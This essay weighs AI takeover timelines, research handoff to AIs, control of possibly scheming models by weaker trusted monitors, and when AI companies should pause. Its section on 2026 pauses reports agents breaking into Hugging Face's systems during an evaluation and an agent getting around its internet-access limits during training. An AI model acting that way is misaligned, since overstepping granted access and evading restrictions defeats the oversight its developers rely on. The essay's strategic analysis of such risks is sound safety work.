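The handoff of research to AIs could also come first. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading AI companies expect to complete it in 2027 or 2028. They argue that handing research over to misaligned AIs would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion, so a slow takeoff wouldn't remove the need for evidence that the AIs doing the research are trustworthy.

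A few people have estimated the time to a loss of control. In November 2026 Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, told an audience there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such an early date an outlier. These estimates are closer to a deadline for a solution than forecasts of superintelligence are, but they count from November 2026 rather than from a capability milestone. Their end point is also vague. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi complained that some people use "loss of control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

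A forecast of the whole interval can be especially misleading for a task that has to wait for more capable AI. In the worked example with r = 1.39, nine doublings of software quality take 17 calendar months, but the first five take 14 of those months. If researchers can solve a problem only with an AI five doublings better than the one that first automated AI R&D, and need the solution by the ninth doubling, they have a little over three calendar months. If putting the solution into use takes eight months, as in the laboratory's schedule for its test, they will be almost five months late even if the AI finds the solution immediately.

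## Working before the milestone, and delaying AI development

Researchers who expect to finish five months late can do some of the work before the capability milestone arrives. People can also delay AI development so the task deadline comes later. But early research has to use systems unlike the dangerous ones, and a developer that delays gives up revenue and perhaps its lead.

### Practising on weak models

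In 2025 the AI safety researcher Cleo Nardo argued for early experiments while accepting much of the criticism of them. Nardo grants that present models can't cause a catastrophe even if people use them carelessly, so experiments on them are poor substitutes for experiments on models that could. Nardo expects about 90% of the real work to happen in a short critical period, between when a company finishes training the first such model and when it starts using it internally. The company may then have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today, and each day of delay might cost it a billion dollars in revenue. Nardo concludes that it is worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, in the critical period.

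A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. Suppose 90% of the work happens in a critical period of 30 days, and the other 10% happens in the two years before it. An average day in the critical period then achieves about 220 times as much as an average day before it, so saving one day of the critical period is worth about seven months of earlier work. If only half of the work happens in the critical period, saving a day is worth less than a month of earlier work.

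Early experiments can save time by giving researchers a rough idea of which techniques work better, so they know which to try first. Researchers can also reuse the software they wrote for the experiments, and they learn who is good at which kind of research. Nardo recommends starting from a problem that people expect to face in the critical period, imitating the most uncertain part of it with current models, and ignoring the exact numerical results. Proving that today's models are safe is less useful practice, because the best argument is that they are too weak to do much harm, an argument that won't apply to later models.

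One critic objected that a misleading experiment can be worse than none, because people may enter the critical period confident in wrong ideas and overlook a fatal problem. A perfectly rational researcher would avoid this by giving weak evidence little weight. Nardo agreed and added that junior researchers are especially likely to take the results too literally. The critic suspected that senior researchers do too, because they are often wrong about what their experiments measure.

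The two positions differ over how often the experiments mislead. Suppose an experiment saves five days in the critical period if its lesson is right and loses 20 days if the lesson is wrong. The experiment is then worth doing only if the lesson has more than an 80% chance of being right. Reusable software is much less exposed to this risk, since a tool for running experiments stays useful even if the first results were misleading.

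Another objection is that there may be no clear critical period. A company might gradually combine several models and tools into a dangerous system and notice the danger only much later. Researchers then couldn't save their effort for the critical period, which undermines the claim that a day of work then is worth months of work now. Early work could still be useful, because if systems change gradually, present models resemble the dangerous ones more closely.

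Even someone who wants to start early should postpone projects that AI will soon make much faster. Suppose a large engineering project would take seven months if researchers started now, but two months if they first waited six months for better AI agents. If they finish ten small projects while they wait, they will have completed eleven projects after eight months instead of one after seven. They would be wrong to wait if other work depends on the large project.

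### Which work gains most from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why some work is worth more when done early and other work when done late. People can't see far into the future clearly, so someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, only to learn that another risk mattered more or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

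But some work is useful for longer if people do it early. This includes finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, acquiring lasting skills, and attracting money and people. Ord thought such work could be ten times as valuable early on. Serial work, whose steps must be done in order, also needs an early start, though he was less certain how early. The business examples he knew suggested a couple of years at most.

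Ord's advice assumed a long wait. In a survey he cites, the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then about 25 years away. If the number of people working on a problem grows by 20% per year, it becomes 95 times larger in 25 years, but only 1.3 times larger in the imaginary laboratory's first window of 18 calendar months. His reasoning now favours direct research for anyone who expects full AI R&D automation in 2027. Researchers also have a much better idea of what the dangerous systems will look like than they had in 2014.

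The older advice still makes sense for people who expect a longer wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a case in which full AI R&D automation arrives by the end of 2045. The safety community would have 20 more years to gather resources and improve its strategy. Takeoff would probably be slower too, so the research window might also be longer. But the field could be so crowded by then that extra money achieves little.

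People can also start long research projects now and have AI agents continue them in a couple of years. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that this works only if the agents pursue the project. The people who start it might therefore have to convince those who direct the agents to continue it, as well as make progress on the problem.

### What other people will do anyway

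Whether early work is useful also depends on who else will do it. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already worry about it will have to do most of the alignment research. He says they should choose an important technical problem and try to solve it.

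In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in AI systems that can't cause a catastrophe. Companies then have commercial reasons to put far more researchers on those problems. People who worry about AI takeover should look for what these researchers will neglect, which requires predicting what different people will find obvious. Shlegeris came to think that companies would use simple versions of some well-known alignment proposals by default. For example, a company training a system to answer questions would use its current system to help judge the new one's answers.

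The experiments with automated researchers support a similar choice of topics. Agents already improve scores on benchmarks for known failures at little cost, so companies will probably do much of that work without encouragement. A researcher with a year before the milestone would usually achieve more by finding failures that have no benchmark, or by developing ways to check research that nobody can score.

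### Future research on today's level of model

Today's models may stay relevant longer than Nardo's argument implies. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* agrees that research on them is generally less valuable than research on the models people worry about, but gives two reasons why future safety work might still use models about as capable as today's.

One reason is that companies may be unable to build much more capable models while staying confident that these aren't scheming. They would then need weaker, trusted models to monitor the stronger ones. They would also need the weaker models for experiments, because a test for misalignment has to distinguish a misaligned model from a normal one, and the comparison is worthless if the supposedly normal model is scheming. The post predicts that the best trusted models will be a lot more capable than today's,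 but considers it plausible that they won't be, especially if dangerous AI arrives soon.

The other reason is that computing power for experiments may become the scarce resource once AI does most of the research labour, which would make it worth spending extra labour on making experiments smaller. The post describes a hypothetical experiment that runs a large model a million times and takes an AI researcher only 1,000 runs of the same model to set up. With ten times as much effort, the researcher finds an equally informative version that uses a model needing 100 times less computing power. The total computing power used, including the researcher's, falls from 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000, a 50-fold reduction. In practice the smaller version would usually be somewhat less informative.

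If either reason holds, test set-ups that researchers build today could be useful to AI researchers for years. The most useful methods would be those that researchers have a principled reason to expect will also work on stronger models. The misleading experiments that worried Nardo's critic would still be a problem, because a million experiments on a weak model can all miss a failure that appears only in a strong model.

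### Lead time and Plans A to E

Some tasks can't start early because they need the actual system. Nardo would like companies to do more safety work between training a model and using it internally, with the previous model doing much of that work. A company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors can spend no longer on this than its lead over them.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with different levels of political will to reduce the risk. Alignment researchers have more time in the situations with more political will.

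| Plan | Who acts | Calendar time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | Almost none |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Time alone can't explain this difference, because a world that could agree on Plan A would also invest more in safety and develop AI more cautiously. Although Plan A has the lowest estimated risk, he wants most effort to go into advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Under Plan E, the priority is to create more political will.

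The AI 2040 roadmap is also written for Plan C but assumes a lead of one to twelve months instead of the original two to nine. If AI speeds up alignment research tenfold, a lead of two to nine months provides 1.7 to 7.5 years of effective research time, while one to twelve months provides 0.8 to 10 years. Two people preparing for Plan C may therefore expect very different amounts of research.

### The case for pausing late

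A company with a short lead has to decide when to use it. Suppose it can pause once, for six calendar months.

| Alignment speed-up during the pause | Effective research time from six calendar months |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 5 years |

But a speed-up of 10 may come very late. In one of its estimates, the roadmap assumes that if AI speeds up AI R&D by a factor g, it speeds up safety research by a factor

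s = g^0.6.

s reaches 10 when g is about 46. One of the authors guesses that g will be between 5 and 100 at minimum handoff capability (Min-H), which would put s between 2.6 and 16. A six-month pause at that point would provide 1.3 to 7.9 effective years. Even these figures may be too high, since the roadmap predicts that safety research will fall further behind once AI is better than the best human coders.

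The roadmap recommends that a company should, by default, pause when its AI reaches Min-H. One reader found its explanation unclear and reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. People should hand over to AIs that have only just reached Min-H, once those AIs are aligned and competent at safety work.
2. The later the pause, the more AI speeds up safety research and the more realistic are the systems that people can study.
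3. Before Min-H, people can keep the risk fairly low by monitoring AIs and restricting what they can do.
4. The company should therefore keep going until Min-H and spend most of its lead there.

The third premise is the weakest. The roadmap says people will probably but not certainly be able to control AIs somewhat more capable than Min-H. If control fails earlier, the company should consider pausing earlier, though the roadmap allows for some risk at that stage to gain more time to prepare the handoff. An earlier pause also makes sense if the company has a large lead, or if its competitors progress mainly by stealing its models. Those competitors slow down whenever the company does, so pausing barely reduces its lead over them.

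The company could also continue past Min-H without handing over. This makes sense if safety research is held back by the AIs' limited abilities and people can reliably control smarter AIs. The authors think human understanding will be the limit instead, because people would have to hold smarter AIs back until they had checked the AIs' work. A company might also go further because it trusts a method to prevent scheming at higher capability levels, or because it wants AI capable enough for another project, such as whole brain emulation. Under Plan D, a safety team may be unable to stop the company.

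A more drastic option is for the company to stop improving its models and let competitors overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety and share the results with whichever developer eventually hands over to its AIs. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that the company takes the danger seriously. But competitors might ignore the results, and the authors think company leaders are quite unlikely to agree to fall behind.

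A pause can also last too long if people insist on understanding everything the AIs do. One argument for an early handoff is based on the assumption that the work needed to deal with outside dangers exceeds the lead time by a factor of 100 to 500. With a lead of three calendar months, that is 25 to 125 years of work, which AIs that have to wait for people could not finish in time. However, close oversight protects people from AIs that scheme but can't yet defeat it, so an early handoff is better only if scheming is unlikely enough compared with the danger from competitors.

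### A model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He asks which launch date would be best for people alive today, who will otherwise die of ageing, disease and other causes. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In the simplest version, people choose between launching now and never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives them a longer life on average when

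(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This doesn't mean they should launch at a risk of 97%, because they can also wait until launching is safer. At current death rates, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If we ignore the small value of the year itself, waiting another year is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5% in relative terms. People should therefore wait if a year would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, because the chance of success would rise from 80% to 85%, a relative gain of more than 6%. They should launch if a year would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, because the relative gain in the chance of success would be only about 1%.

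Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once people have the actual system. Progress is very fast for some weeks or months, stays fast for around a year, continues for several years at about the old pace, and then becomes very slow. For many settings, the best plan is to pause between reaching AGI and fully deploying it, usually for months or a few years. In some cases it is best to reach AGI sooner and then pause. If people can test how dangerous the system is, they do better still by choosing when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date.

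The model explains why a short, late pause can be better than a long, early one. Like the roadmap, though, it assumes a burst of progress once researchers can work with the real system, so it isn't independent evidence that such a burst will happen. It also leaves out future generations. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that counting them can make even very long delays worthwhile if the delays make extinction less likely. In the discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter defending the paper also says that the paper's focus on existing people isn't necessarily the right one all things considered.

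### The case for pausing sooner

Planning to pause at a late milestone leaves little room for error. The imaginary laboratory has three calendar months between Min-H and its first takeover-capable AI. If it takes four months to recognise that it has reached Min-H, it will try to pause a month after the dangerous model starts work. If it planned to pause at initial transformative AI instead, it could take four months to recognise that milestone and still pause fourteen months before the dangerous model starts work. Katja Grace, in *AI pause*, similarly argues that people who wait until they are confident that current models are dangerous will start much too late.

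A late pause may also never happen. Human-level AI will be worth so much money that stopping at that point could be harder than stopping now. *Stop AI now* argues that company leaders probably won't be able to stop at the critical moment, even if they recognise the danger. By then, a dangerous AI may already have escaped, or nobody may still have enough control over AI development to stop it.

Grace adds that people should practise pausing before they attempt the most important pause in history, and that a successful early pause would show the public that institutions can change the course of technology. In a discussion of her argument, one person suggested that COVID had left the world less prepared for the next pandemic, which would be a counterexample to the idea that practice helps. Another replied that people still remember how they adapted and would probably take a new pandemic more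 seriously at the start.

The practice gained from an early pause could be worth more than the research done during it. Suppose a late six-month pause, at a speed-up of 10, has a 30% chance of happening and is therefore worth 1.5 effective years on average. An early six-month pause without any help from AI adds half an effective year. If it also raises the chance of the late pause to 50%, it adds another whole year. But Bostrom warns that people might find an early pause pointless and become less willing to pause again. If the chance of the late pause instead falls to 10%, the early pause loses half an effective year overall.

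An early pause can also use up a company's lead, and *Slowing AI* explains that a lead used now can't be used later. The post therefore recommends slowing AI in ways that preserve the leaders' advantage. A temporary ban on only the largest training runs would reduce that advantage, because it would hold back the leading companies more than the others. If every developer paused for the same six months, the leader would keep its lead and could pause again at Min-H.

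People could slow AI development early and still pause it later. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence says it is most important to pause before training a model that could make humans entirely obsolete, but it also favors slowing down now and slowing further later. People could also agree now to pause at a stated milestone, which one commenter on *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some* distinguishes from agreeing to pause at some unspecified time. Another commenter thinks the post is too optimistic that an enforceable pause could be set up in weeks or months. If a treaty takes longer than that, negotiators who wait for Min-H will almost certainly be too late, so they need to start well before development has to stop.

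*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because "pause" implies that development will resume automatically. Under a moratorium, people would have to make a convincing case for resuming. Ord hasn't decided what the moratorium should cover, but the options include a ceiling on capability, a limit on annual capability growth, and limits on the computing power companies use to automate AI R&D.

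Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to secret projects or the military, enforcement might require an oppressive state, and better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. One critic replied that several of these describe a failed pause, which doesn't show that racing ahead is safer. The critic is right about secret projects, because they mean the pause didn't stop everyone. The sudden jump is a more serious problem, since it could happen even if everyone obeyed the pause. If the pause adds one effective year of research but the jump then removes two, alignment researchers end up with less time than they would have had without a pause.

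### Pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

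In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses are some evidence against the view that companies will never stop when it matters. But two weeks at an alignment speed-up of 3 provides only six effective weeks, even if researchers spend all of it on alignment. The companies were also reacting to incidents, whereas pausing at Min-H would require them to stop because of a capability measurement, possibly when nothing had gone wrong and the new model was extremely valuable.

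Others asked for much longer delays. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two". In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown that year. An extra year or two would be worth three to six effective years at a speed-up of 3, or 10 to 20 at a speed-up of 10. It matches the time in Greenblatt's Plan B, but a company with a lead of a few months can't provide it alone.

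The AI Futures Project recommends a delay to 2040, which is about as long as the delay in Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to do this by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. The ten extra calendar years would amount to ten effective years even if AI never sped up alignment research.
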